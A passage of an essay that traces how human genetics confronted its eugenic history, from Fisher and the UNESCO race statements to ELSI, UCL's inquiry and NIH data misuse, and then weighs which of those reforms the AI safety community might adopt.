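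The eugenicists also helped Ronald Fisher start his career. During the First World War, their society paid him £100 a year and his weekly train fare for about a quarter of his working time. He wrote several important early papers in its offices, according to Aylward and colleagues. Francis Galton left his fortune to University College London (UCL) in 1911 to pay for a chair of eugenics, and Sample Space (2021) traces the university's statistics department directly to that bequest.

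American genetics was just as closely tied to eugenics. *Facing Our History* (2023), the American Society of Human Genetics' report on its own past, describes the Eugenics Record Office, which the geneticist Charles Davenport opened at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910. A railway magnate's widow funded it at first, and later the Carnegie Institution did. Its staff drew up family trees to trace "feeblemindedness", criminality and alcoholism. Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, advised Congress on immigration and wrote a model sterilisation law that several American states and Nazi Germany used.

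Some geneticists kept their distance from the eugenics movement. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, sympathised with the movement's aims but never joined the eugenics society. In 1921 he told its members that alliances between pure and applied science were as dangerous as those of spiders, in which one partner is apt to eat the other.

### Why eugenics declined

One common explanation is that geneticists gave up eugenics once they understood heredity better. The arithmetic of sterilisation shows why this is too simple. Suppose that only people with two copies of a recessive gene have some condition, and that people choose partners without regard to it. If the gene's frequency is q, the share of people with the condition is q². If none of them have children, the gene's frequency after n generations is:

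qₙ = q ÷ (1 + nq)

When one person in 100 has the condition, the gene's frequency, q, is 0.1. One generation of sterilisation reduces the number of affected people by 17.4 per cent, and three generations by 41 per cent. Fisher published figures like these in 1924, and the Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies. But most copies of a rare gene are in healthy carriers, so the decline soon slows. By the same formula, it would take about 300 generations to go from three affected people in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

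Punnett had already done a similar calculation and arrived at over 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Critics of eugenics seized on this result, but Punnett concluded that eugenicists should find the healthy carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose attacked the assumption behind these calculations, that "feeblemindedness" was a simple inherited condition. In 1938 he published a survey of patients in Colchester which showed that mental disability had many causes, some of them environmental. He later used Fisher's statistical methods to argue that a slightly better environment could easily outweigh any effect of differences in family size. Advances in genetics therefore helped both supporters and critics of eugenics at different times.

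The report by the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) gives another common explanation, that support for eugenics collapsed when people learned what the Nazis had done. *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past* (Resta and Paul, 2023) disputes this explanation as out of date. Sterilisation continued in law and practice after the war, and ASHG's own report notes that North Carolina sterilised more people after the war than before. Prominent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, still argued in the 1960s and 1970s that society needed to control human reproduction.

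### The UNESCO statements on race

Britain's society of geneticists declined to break publicly with race science in 1934. Geneticists had another chance after the war, when UNESCO wanted an authoritative answer to Nazi doctrine. Social scientists wrote most of UNESCO's 1950 statement on race, its first. They called race less a biological fact than a "social myth" and claimed that biology supported an ethic of universal brotherhood. Geneticists and physical anthropologists complained that UNESCO had hardly consulted them and that the statement went beyond the evidence.

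UNESCO therefore asked a second panel, made up mostly of these critics, to write a new statement in 1951. The panel kept race as a biological way of classifying people, based on differences in gene frequencies between populations with blurred boundaries. But it found no basis for believing that these groups differed in their inborn capacity for intellectual and emotional development. ASHG's report describes the second statement as treating race as a social construct, but that description fits the first statement better.

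Geneticists disagreed even about the revised text, and UNESCO published their comments in 1952. Fisher wanted to reverse the key sentence to say that science gave "a firm basis for believing" that groups differ in these capacities, because they differ in so many genes. H. J. Muller supported the statement's purpose but thought it would be strange if races had no average hereditary differences in mental traits. He expected those differences to be small compared with the differences within any race.

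Walter Bodmer, a former student of Fisher's, and his co-authors defend Fisher in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (2021). They read Fisher's comment as a prediction that groups with different gene frequencies should show some differences in behaviour. But differences in gene frequency can cancel each other out, which weakens the prediction. Fisher also called his basis "firm" before anyone had identified any of the genes involved.

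### New names

In 1945 Penrose succeeded Fisher as UCL's Galton Professor of Eugenics, a title that embarrassed him so much that he avoided using the department's headed notepaper. In 1954 he renamed the department's journal from *Annals of Eugenics* to *Annals of Human Genetics*. Its original subtitle had included the phrase "the scientific study of racial problems". He didn't manage to rename the department until 1963, because university administrators dreaded the legal and financial complications of altering Galton's bequest.

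Penrose's new names described a real change, because his laboratory had turned to the medical study of genetic conditions. He had also mocked eugenics so effectively that leaders of the Eugenics Society privately called his remarks "just about our most serious problem".

*Race biology*, a history of genetics in the Nordic countries, reports that university departments there changed their names in the 1950s, but that the sterilisation laws lasted about 15 years longer. Geneticists continued to advise hospitals and doctors until those laws ended.

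The eugenics societies were slower to change their names. The American Eugenics Society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. The British society became the Galton Institute in 1989 and the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021.

Some of the societies' leaders hoped to achieve their old aims by using less conspicuous language. In 1960 the British society's council resolved to pursue "crypto-eugenics", which meant promoting eugenic ends by less obvious means, such as funding family-planning organisations. Frederick Osborn, who had led the American society for years, wrote in 1968 that eugenicists were more likely to reach their goals under another name. A new name is therefore poor evidence of reform unless the work has changed too.

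### Medical genetics and counselling

After the war, human geneticists increasingly worked with patients. They learned to detect extra or missing chromosomes, to diagnose some conditions before birth and to screen newborns for phenylketonuria, which causes severe disability unless the child follows a special diet. Sheldon Reed, an American geneticist, coined the term "genetic counselling" in 1947 for advising families about inherited conditions. He later said that families would probably have rejected the service if he had presented it as eugenics.

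Many of the people involved had supported eugenics. ASHG's founders wanted to restore the credibility of human genetics when they set up the society in 1948, but nine of its presidents also served as directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society before 1972. They included Reed and Claude Nash Herndon, who advised North Carolina's sterilisation programme and performed involuntary sterilisations himself.

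Genetic counsellors gradually adopted the rule that they should inform families and let them decide. This protected patients from the kind of pressure the sterilisation boards had used. But Resta and Paul point out that, until the 1980s, most studies of whether counselling worked measured its effect on the number of disabled children born or on parents' decisions about having children. If counselling counts as successful when fewer disabled people are born, it still has a eugenic aim, even if every patient chooses freely.

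### Kevles and Comfort

The historian Daniel Kevles gave the standard account of this period in his 1985 book *In the Name of Eugenics*. He distinguished the older "mainline" eugenicists, who mixed crude genetics with race and class prejudice, from the "reform" eugenicists who emerged in the 1930s, such as Julian Huxley, J. B. S. Haldane and Osborn. The reformers wanted better science and were open to minimum wages, decent housing and birth control. In trying to give eugenics a sound scientific basis, they helped found modern human genetics, which then developed into a medical science with different aims.

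DiMarco, Fair and Maldonado suggest in *How to Be an Anti-Eugenicist* that Kevles may have made the reformers look too different from their predecessors, because the reformers were "often just as racist". Osborn's writings support this criticism. In 1966 he wrote that science had thoroughly disproved Anglo-Saxon superiority. But in 1954, in a "Eugenics Credo" quoted in *Christianity and Eugenics*, he had complained of the popular belief that all races were "the same" and claimed that racial mixture was generally harmful. Fisher does not fit Kevles's scheme either, since he was a first-rate scientist but had little sympathy with the reformers' politics.

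In *The Science of Human Perfection* (2012), the historian Nathaniel Comfort argues that American medical geneticists have always aimed both to relieve suffering and to improve human beings, and that the two aims cannot be cleanly separated. In his view, doctors kept what he calls the "eugenic impulse" after the Second World War and brought it into the clinic, where they could pursue it one family at a time.

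The evidence from the American societies favours Comfort for the first few decades. Penrose's laboratory is the best example for Kevles, because Penrose wholly rejected the aim of improving the population and still built one of the world's leading centres of human genetics. The two historians disagree less about the facts than about whether a voluntary wish for healthier children is eugenic. If a practice is eugenic only when it aims to change the population, most genetic counselling today is not eugenic, though much of it was in 1960.

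### Keeping out of the race debate

Respectable human geneticists also tried to stay out of political arguments, including some about genetics. In the 1960s William Shockley, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist with no training in genetics, began campaigning on the claim that Black Americans were genetically inferior in intelligence. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) decided against a public reply because it feared its members would not agree on one. In 1967 it set up a Social Issues Committee, which chose to work on newborn screening instead.

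The committee lapsed in 1968, and ASHG revived it a year later in response to Arthur Jensen's article on race and IQ. Its members seriously doubted his methods, but they issued no statement because they "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". Meanwhile, segregationists were citing the article, and in 1970 Jensen testified before Congress alongside opponents of school integration. When ASHG finally held a panel on the heritability of IQ in 1974, Jensen was one of the speakers.

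Other geneticists were bolder. Stanford's genetics department publicly dismissed Shockley's argument as a "pseudo-scientific justification for class and race prejudice", according to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*. In 1967 the National Academy of Sciences published a statement against his claims, prepared under the geneticist James Neel. The Genetics Society of America stated in a 1976 resolution that there was no convincing evidence for or against a genetic difference in intelligence between races.

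That resolution shows what ASHG could have said. The society's committee was right that nobody had refuted Jensen, but it could have told Congress and the courts that he had not established his claim either. ASHG's silence made it easier for segregationists to present the science as settled in their favour.

### Ethics inside the Human Genome Project

James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, became the first head of the American government's genome programme in 1988. He immediately announced that it would spend part of its money on ethical questions. This led to ELSI, a programme of research on the ethical, legal and social implications of the Human Genome Project. ELSI started with about 3 per cent of the National Institutes of Health's (NIH) genome budget, and in 1993 Congress required at least 5 per cent. The whole project cost the United States about $2.7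 billion, so a share of 3 to 5 per cent would be $80 million to $135 million, more than any science had ever spent on examining its own effects.

ELSI grants paid for hundreds of studies on subjects such as privacy, consent and how people react to learning their genetic risks. They also created a profession, since many of the lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who now work on genetics began with them. The programme most clearly influenced policy on genetic discrimination. In 1995 a working group attached to it helped draft recommendations against health insurers using genetic information, and a bill on the subject reached Congress the same year. After long campaigning by ASHG and others, the bill became law in 2008 as the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurers and employers but not life insurance.

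Critics complained that ELSI had no power over the science. Its researchers could publish a warning about an experiment, but they could not stop, delay or defund it. They also depended on grants from the institute whose work they were examining. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives called for an independent body to review policy, because ELSI had no reliable way to turn research into rules. The lawyer Lori Andrews, who chaired the working group, resigned in 1996 after complaining that it lacked independence, and NIH soon disbanded it. Andrews later recalled Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done.

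Defenders of ELSI reply that its job was to inform decisions, and that scientists would never have cooperated with a group that could veto their experiments. The long campaign for a law against genetic discrimination supports their view, since Congress could use the programme's research without giving it any power over laboratories. But the campaign required little of geneticists, who wanted the law themselves because patients were avoiding genetic tests and research for fear of losing insurance.

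ELSI found it harder to get geneticists to speak about race. After *The Bell Curve* was published in 1994, the working group wrote a rebuttal of its claims about genes and intelligence. ASHG declined to endorse the rebuttal, saying it did not understand the book's methods well enough. But the society's journal printed the rebuttal several months after its release.

Outsiders had more influence on the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan led by the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza to collect DNA from populations around the world. Its supporters expected the results to discredit racism. Indigenous groups feared that companies would patent their genes and that researchers would take their samples and give nothing back. In 1995 a coalition of these groups issued a declaration opposing the project. Two years later the National Research Council said in a review that the project could go ahead only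 if it dealt with its ethical problems. The project never got the money for its original plan. *The ‘ethic of knowledge’ and responsible science* reports that, after charges of "bio-colonialism" and racial thinking, the project's main purpose came to be presented as medical.

### University College London

German geneticists were among the first to make an official statement about their history. *Historical awareness and historical responsibility in German human genetics* records that their professional society, at its first congress in 1989, rejected any use of genetic testing for eugenic purposes, citing the field's history. A 2007 position paper added that human geneticists have a special responsibility to prevent anything similar.

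UCL acted only after a scandal. In January 2018 the London Student, a student newspaper, revealed that James Thompson, an honorary senior lecturer in psychology, had been hosting the invitation-only London Conference on Intelligence at UCL. The Independent reported that about 24 people attended and learned the venue only at the last minute. Some speakers discussed race and eugenics. The conference had met in a building named after Karl Pearson, UCL's first professor of eugenics. Fifteen attendees later replied in the journal *Intelligence* that the press had misrepresented it.

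UCL set up two inquiries. A small internal team investigated the conference and finished its report in 2018, but UCL did not publish it until February 2020, with heavy redactions. The team found that Thompson should have told the university about the speakers and subjects but had not. The second inquiry, led by the law professor Iyiola Solanke, examined the history of eugenics at UCL. It recommended an apology, new names for buildings and changes to teaching, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists* (2020).

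More than half of the 16 members of Solanke's inquiry refused to sign its report. One of them, the historian Joe Cain, objected that it concentrated on race and on Galton, although British eugenicists had also targeted poor European migrants, Jews and disabled people. In *Review of UCL Eugenics Inquiry*, he added that the inquiry had never investigated the conference that prompted it. He had repeatedly asked it to, and Solanke eventually said that she alone had decided against it. It therefore remains unclear whether Thompson was an isolated case. An anonymous member of the inquiry told Prospect, for *The secret history of Britain's universities and eugenics* (2020), that the important question was why someone with Thompson's views had a post at all, rather than how he had booked a room.

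In 2020 UCL removed the names of Galton and Pearson from its buildings and lecture theatres, and Fisher's name from a research centre. In January 2021 it formally apologised for its part in developing and spreading eugenics. Its provost, Michael Arthur, said, "As a community, we reject eugenics entirely," as quoted in Pi Media's *UCL issues formal apology for past involvement in eugenics movement*. The university also promised to teach more of this history and to improve the experience of disabled students and staff, promises that matter more than the names but are much harder to check.

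### James Watson

Watson, the founder of ELSI, became the best-known example of a geneticist punished for his views on race. In 2007 he told a British newspaper that he was gloomy about Africa's prospects because, he suggested, Africans were less intelligent than white people. He apologised and said there was no scientific basis for such a belief. He had for decades led Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which stands on the site of the old Eugenics Record Office. The laboratory removed him from his administrative duties, and he retired as chancellor.

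According to KFF Health News' *Lab Strips DNA Scientist Watson Of His Last Remaining Honorary Positions*, Watson kept an office and three honorary titles at the laboratory, which still had a graduate school named after him and gave him a 90th birthday party in 2018. In January 2019 he said in a television documentary that his views had not changed. UPI (2019) reported that the laboratory then called his statements "reprehensible, unsupported by science" and revoked the titles. It took his name off the graduate school in 2020, and he died in 2025.

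It was reasonable for the laboratory to accept Watson's apology in 2007 and to act when he withdrew it. Its second response was also clearer about the science, which may have done more good than taking titles away from a man of 90. Geneticists rejected Watson's opinion because he had no evidence for it, but nobody proposed to stop using the structure of DNA, which anyone could check.

### ASHG's report and apology

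ASHG also became more willing to speak out. In 2007 it called Watson's remarks "tragically misguided", though only after he had apologised. In 2018, when white supremacists were using ancestry tests and genetics papers to support their claims, the society denounced attempts to link genetics with racial supremacy. It said that genetics gives no basis for dividing humanity into biologically separate races and that "racial purity" is scientifically meaningless.

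The society began the research for *Facing Our History* in 2021, with a panel of 13 geneticists, historians and other scholars. It published the report in January 2023, together with an apology for the early leaders who had promoted eugenics and for its own "reticence and silence" when it could have answered racist uses of genetics (ASHG, 2023). ASHG's *Member Letter* (2023) lists what the society promised to do next, including changes to its journals, meetings and training. The society also suspended naming its prizes after people. Its highest award had been named after William Allan, a doctor who promoted sterilisation and whom Herndon regarded as his mentor.

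The report is most useful on the society's own conduct, because it quotes committees explaining why they stayed silent. Its history of eugenics is weaker. Resta and Paul praise ASHG for making the effort but complain that the report presents Muller simply as a critic of eugenics. In the 1932 speech that the report quotes, Muller also said it was "unquestionable" that "imbeciles" should be sterilised. Resta and Paul also ask why the apology came more than thirty years after historians documented the society's links to eugenics, which the report does not explain.

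Some scientists fear that such efforts will discourage legitimate research. Wu (2023), in *The genetics of race differentiation*, complains that a journal accepted a paper on the mixed ancestry of Uyghurs and then dropped it just before publication, with only a vague reference to ASHG's work on past injustice. Wu does not name the journal, so it is hard to tell what happened. Research on Uyghur DNA also raises the question of whether people under heavy state surveillance can freely consent to it.

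### Labels for populations

In March 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published guidance, requested by NIH, on how geneticists should describe groups of people. It said they should not use race as a stand-in for genetic variation and should explain why they chose each label. For many purposes it recommended measuring how genetically similar people are to one another or to a reference sample. It also said that researchers who think diet or pollution explains a difference between groups should measure that directly instead of using a racial label in its place.

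The guidance allows researchers to use race when they study the effects of racism or unequal medical care, because the relevant factor in those studies may be how society classifies people. It is not binding, although funders and journals can choose to enforce it.

Geneticists had been changing their vocabulary for decades. Julia Byeon and colleagues found that the share of papers in ASHG's journal using the word "race" fell from 22 per cent in the first decade of a seventy-year period to 5 per cent in the last. "Ancestry" and "ethnicity" became more common over the same period, so some authors may have been using new words for the same idea. In 2024 a paper from All of Us, a large NIH project designed to include more minorities, printed a chart of participants' DNA coloured by race and ethnicity. Other geneticists objected that the method exaggerated the gaps between groups and made races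 look like separate biological clusters.

### Who may use genetic data

Rules about access to genetic data have more force than advice about words, because an institution can refuse to hand the data over. One dispute showed why participants might want that protection. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers at Arizona State University took DNA samples from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that the samples were for research on diabetes. Researchers also used them to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. The tribe sued, and in 2010 received $700,000 and got its samples back.

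NIH lets outside scientists apply for the genetic data it holds. Applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have their institution's approval and explain what they plan to do. The agency discourages "stigmatizing research", which might promote negative stereotypes of a group. Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the US Federal Communications Commission, has compared this attitude to the persecution of Galileo. The comparison is strained, because people who gave their DNA for medical research can reasonably object to other uses. But officials who can reject a study for its subject could also block good but unwelcome research.

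The rules also depend on applicants telling the truth. In a New York Times investigation, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, McIntire (2026) describes how a small group of researchers evaded them. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked for data from a study of children in Philadelphia, saying he wanted to compare brain size and cognitive ability in males and females. A month earlier his collaborator John Fuerst had suggested in an email that sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race. Pesta denies misleading NIH and says his research is sound.

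Jordan Lasker, Pesta and others published the resulting paper, on ancestry and intelligence, in 2019. Bird and colleagues later criticised its admixture method. McIntire identifies Lasker as the blogger Crémieux, whom Manifest hosted. A month after the paper appeared, NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data. About a year later, while still investigating him, the agency approved his request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 American children.

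In 2021 NIH suspended Pesta's access to its data for three years, its most severe penalty until then, and Cleveland State dismissed him in 2022. By then the data had spread beyond his control. The group has used the two studies to produce at least 16 papers that rank ethnic groups by IQ or suggest that Black people earn less because they are less intelligent. AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, have cited some of these papers in answers about race and intelligence.

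According to McIntire, the Pioneer Fund gave tens of thousands of dollars to a foundation that Pesta and Fuerst had created to pay for their research. The fund's first president, in 1937, was Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office.

McIntire counted at least 63 occasions since 2007 on which NIH data had gone to the wrong people, been used for unapproved purposes or been exposed to theft. NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests since then, so known failures are rare. But the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, warned in 2025 that NIH could not properly monitor how researchers used the data and might be missing violations. NIH now makes users of the ABCD data complete training and pass a test, which may prevent careless mistakes but would not have stopped someone who intended to mislead it. In Britain, the managers of a national genetic database refused access to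 Emil Kirkegaard, another of Pesta's collaborators, and his colleagues because they were not "bona fide researchers".

Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026) argues for stronger protection. The ABCD scientists defend wide access in ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* and say the newspaper gave a misleading account of their work. Both have a point, since hundreds of legitimate papers on subjects such as sleep and addiction rely on data from the two projects. Checking applicants' earlier publications and refusing new requests from anyone under investigation would be better than closing the data, and would have kept the ABCD data from Pesta in 2020.

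No access rule can prevent misuse of results that are already public. In April 2026 a team at Harvard reported from ancient DNA that gene variants that predict test scores in living people had become more common in western Eurasia over the past ten thousand years. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how race-science writers use such findings, and argues that the evidence contradicts their conclusions by the standards of the geneticists who built these methods. Geneticists can answer such writers only by explaining the results well and quickly, which genetics societies avoided doing in the 1960s.

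### Changes in practice, and trust

The greatest improvement is in how doctors and researchers treat people. American and European geneticists no longer sit on boards that order sterilisations, patients can refuse a test, and research on human subjects needs consent. Geneticists were only partly responsible for these changes, many of which resulted from lawsuits, civil-rights campaigns and general rules on medical research. Many also came before any professional society apologised.

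It is much harder to say whether people trust geneticists more, because no survey seems to have compared trust before and after ASHG's or UCL's apology. Researchers often use participation in studies as a rough guide instead. According to ASHG's report, only 3.5 per cent of participants in genomic studies had African, Hispanic or unspecified ancestry. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study®* partly attributes the shortage of non-white volunteers to the racist history of behaviour genetics.

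But researchers' failure to invite minorities may explain more of their low participation than distrust does. In 2006 David Wendler and colleagues compared consent rates in 20 health studies covering more than 70,000 people, and found that minorities were about as willing as white people to take part when asked. The All of Us program has since recruited nearly half its participants from racial and ethnic minorities by deliberately reaching out to them.

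When the ABCD scientists learned that others had misused their data, they decided not to tell the families. Angela Laird, who helps to run the study in Florida, said that many of her participants were Black or Hispanic and that reading the papers would have upset them. Several families told McIntire that they should have heard the news from the study and would never have joined had they known. The organisers sent ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* only after the article came out. The letter condemned the misuse and acknowledged that some families were dismayed at not having heard sooner. ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* explains that no names or addresses had leaked, but the families objected to what others had done with their children's data and to the study keeping it from them.

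## Which of the steps genetics took would suit AI safety?

Geneticists were responsible for far more harm than AI safety researchers have been. They supplied the science behind the sterilisation laws, and a few of them performed the operations. Critics of AI safety can fairly say that people who feared AGI helped start the companies now racing to build it, but that was a failure of judgement unrelated to heredity. The institutional ties differ too. Smithsonian Magazine reports that three early presidents of the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) held leading posts in the American Eugenics Society while in office, whereas nobody has found an AI safety organisation that shared a president with a eugenics society.

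Genetics also had patients, and parents whose newborn needed a test for phenylketonuria wanted the field to survive, whatever its founders had believed. If AI safety succeeds, it prevents a disaster, and nobody can identify the people it saved. AI safety therefore depends more than genetics did on people trusting its researchers, so a scandal could do it more damage.

AI safety is younger than genetics, and most of its founders are alive to answer for themselves. Its membership is also looser. ASHG's board could apologise for the society's early leaders because it runs the same society. AI safety has no equivalent body. When the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's email, Oliver Habryka objected that it was claiming to speak for people it did not represent.

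### Names and statements

Renaming AI safety would be easy but would achieve very little. Lionel Penrose took "eugenics" out of his journal's title because his laboratory no longer did eugenics, but the words "AI safety" have no such history. Several organisations have changed their names for other reasons. The World Transhumanist Association is now Humanity+, Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving, and the British and American governments have removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

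A change of name can also look like concealment, and it was concealment when British eugenicists adopted "crypto-eugenics". Individuals who hide their affiliation run a similar risk. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* describes how its writer changes the subject when someone at a party guesses that they are an effective altruist. That is understandable, but a colleague who found out later might wonder what else the writer had left out.

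That writer would prefer a clear public condemnation, which the Centre for Effective Altruism attempted in an ambiguous paragraph. The Genetics Society of America's 1976 resolution is a better model, because it stated what the evidence on race and intelligence did and did not show. AI safety researchers are not experts on that evidence, but they can quote people who are.

Since AI safety has no professional society, the obvious form for a statement is an open letter. AI safety campaigners are good at organising these, as the 2023 letter asking for a pause showed, but nobody seems to have organised one about race science. A letter would take little money or effort, though it would cause a quarrel. It would meet Habryka's objection, because people would sign only for themselves. It might reassure a Black researcher deciding whether to attend a conference, but it would not help a minister decide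 whether to trust a safety test.

### Inquiries and apologies

ASHG spent about a year on its inquiry and used an outside contractor as well as its expert panel. An inquiry into AI safety as a whole would probably find less new material, because the Extropians' emails and the effective altruists' forum are already public and hostile readers have searched them.

Smaller inquiries could establish things that only insiders know. The Future of Life Institute could publish a full account of how it came to approve a grant to a far-right newspaper's foundation. The Centre for Effective Altruism could say whether it ever used the scoring system based partly on IQ that Carla Cremer described. Two university inquiries had faults worth avoiding. Oxford investigated Bostrom but left him to publish an extract of the result, and University College London's historical inquiry did not cover the conference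 that had prompted it. Resta and Paul admired ASHG's willingness to examine its past but found serious faults in the history it produced, so an organisation would do well to hire historians who have no stake in the findings.

A survey would be cheaper and would show how many AI safety researchers hold hereditarian views about race, which no archive can. Critics and defenders are both guessing at the number. Effective altruists already survey themselves regularly. In the 2024 results that Forlini cites, 68.8 per cent of respondents were male, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32.4. Someone could ask AI safety researchers a few anonymous questions about race and genetics in the same way. Some people would lie or refuse to answer, and the result might be embarrassing, but it would be better than guessing.

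An apology has to come from someone who did wrong or an institution that inherited the responsibility. Bostrom could apologise for his own email, but AI safety researchers cannot sensibly apologise for Julian Huxley, because they never ran his society. An apology from them would also endorse the claim that their field descends from eugenics, which the evidence only partly supports.

### Platforms and data

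Genetics agencies can refuse to release data to someone they distrust. AI safety organisations hold little data of that kind, but they control conferences, forums and buildings. LessOnline's organisers say they are already stricter than Manifest's about whom they invite.

A complete ban on hereditarians would be hard to define and go further than geneticists have gone. ASHG had Arthur Jensen on its 1974 panel about the heritability of IQ, where the audience was qualified to judge what he said. A festival about prediction markets usually has no such audience. Organisers could therefore invite people to speak about race and genetics only when a specialist is there to answer them, and could publish the reasons for their invitations. They would lose some popular guests and have some arguments with their friends, but people who now stay away might come.

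Chatbots have cited papers that Bryan Pesta's group based on misused genetic data. AI safety researchers who test models for dangerous advice could also test whether a model presents a genetic racial gap in intelligence as established fact. This would address a present harm without requiring anyone to agree about the field's history.

### Paying for ethics research

The genome programme's ELSI grants are the easiest measure to cost. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. If it set aside 3 to 5 per cent of that $490 million for ethics research, the same share as the genome programme, the research would get about $15 million to $25 million a year. ELSI averaged roughly $6 million to $10 million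 a year over the Human Genome Project's thirteen years, not adjusted for inflation. One foundation could therefore pay for a larger programme than ELSI, which created a profession in genetics.

The money could support research on who bears the risks of AI, whose values are built into safety tests and how the field's present views developed. But ELSI's lack of independence would be a worse problem in AI safety, where one private donor dominates funding. Jacobin, a socialist magazine hostile to effective altruism, complains that AI safety funding mostly circulates within a self-selecting community. Money for an ethics programme would also stay within that community unless outsiders chose who received the grants.

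### Cremer and Kemp's proposals

The fullest plan for reform, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), came from inside the field more than a year before Bostrom's email resurfaced. Cremer was then at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp was at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk, and described this approach as a mixture of transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the total amount of well-being they contain.

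Cremer and Kemp point out that, under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Few people would agree. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to let a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone should take, though they do not conclude that the group's outlook is false.

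*Democratising Risk* (2024), a book chapter that republishes an earlier argument, asks researchers to state their moral assumptions and to study how likely a catastrophe is separately from what would make it bad. It also calls for the field to recruit people with different values and to put its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. These proposals address the complaint that a few people presume to speak for humanity. They don't depend on the history of eugenics, but that history makes the complaint more serious.

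Citizens' assemblies are affordable (Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, cost about £520,000), but it is less certain that they would judge AI risk well. Cremer and Kemp cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of abler individuals. That result holds only under certain conditions, and it doesn't show that citizens would be good at forecasting what AI will do. Cremer and Kemp make a stronger argument when they say that the people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it.

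One effective altruist replied that democratic control of funding would make it impossible to fund long shots or find neglected causes. This is a good objection to letting assemblies award grants, but a much weaker one to letting them judge policies, since a donor could still fund an unpopular idea and leave citizens to decide whether a government should adopt it.

Cremer also wanted to change how the field treats its critics. When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that the two of them had lost friends and collaborators over it. Senior scholars had privately told them that people who criticised central figures might lose funding, though Cremer did not know whether this was true. Cremer called on effective altruists to break up the large funders, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers and fund critical work. William MacAskill replied that he would be excited to fund serious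 criticism, and in 2022 effective altruists held a contest for criticism with $100,000 in prizes.

A contest is welcome, but it does not protect critics whose next salary depends on the people they criticise. Cremer and Kemp calculated that Open Philanthropy, the main funder, had given $196 million in total for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021. It now spends more than that in a year. Fixed-term grants that a donor cannot withdraw, with independent reviewers deciding on renewal, would cost little and would help critics of every kind, including those who want to write about race.

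### Bringing safety and ethics together

Penrose reformed his department mainly by changing what it studied. AI safety researchers could do the same by working on some of the harms that ethics researchers say they neglect. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, which might require a model both to treat social groups fairly and to resist users who try to trick it into dangerous behaviour. They also want joint conference tracks, with reviewers from both sides, that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They add that the methods safety researchers use to read a model's internal workings could help ethics researchers audit it.

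The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI already brings the two groups to one conference, although its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks. Companies could follow the example of Nvidia, whose safety policy covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an ethics committee to review such cases. A combined test could also catch harms that safety measures cause, such as the bias in filters for toxic language.

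Silva and Oduro worry that safety researchers will take over research on race on their own terms, and would prefer an evaluation system accountable to Black communities. Their worry is reasonable, because 94 per cent of the safety papers they studied relied on automated metrics, and a joint benchmark could easily become another number that engineers try to raise. Involving the people affected in designing the test would make it slower and more expensive, but also more likely to measure the harm they experience.

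### An authority outside the early community

Governments have tried to give AI safety authority that does not depend on its founders. After the 2023 summit in Britain, they commissioned a scientific review under Yoshua Bengio. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew on 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the staff. The writers had full control of the contents and made no policy recommendations, which partly separates evidence from values, as Cremer and Kemp want.

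The early community still contributed to it. Besides Bengio, the 2026 edition had 33 writers. Two work at Forethought and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a team in Bostrom's institute. Anders Sandberg reviewed it informally. But the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about AI doom, and Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the *Science* article "AI safety on whose terms?". An official who distrusts longtermists can use the results without relying on any longtermist.

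The dispute over UNESCO's first statement on race shows why the choice of experts matters. UNESCO entrusted the second statement mostly to critics of the first. Bengio's reviews are closer to the second statement because they include sceptics, and the experts on the 2025 review wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions".

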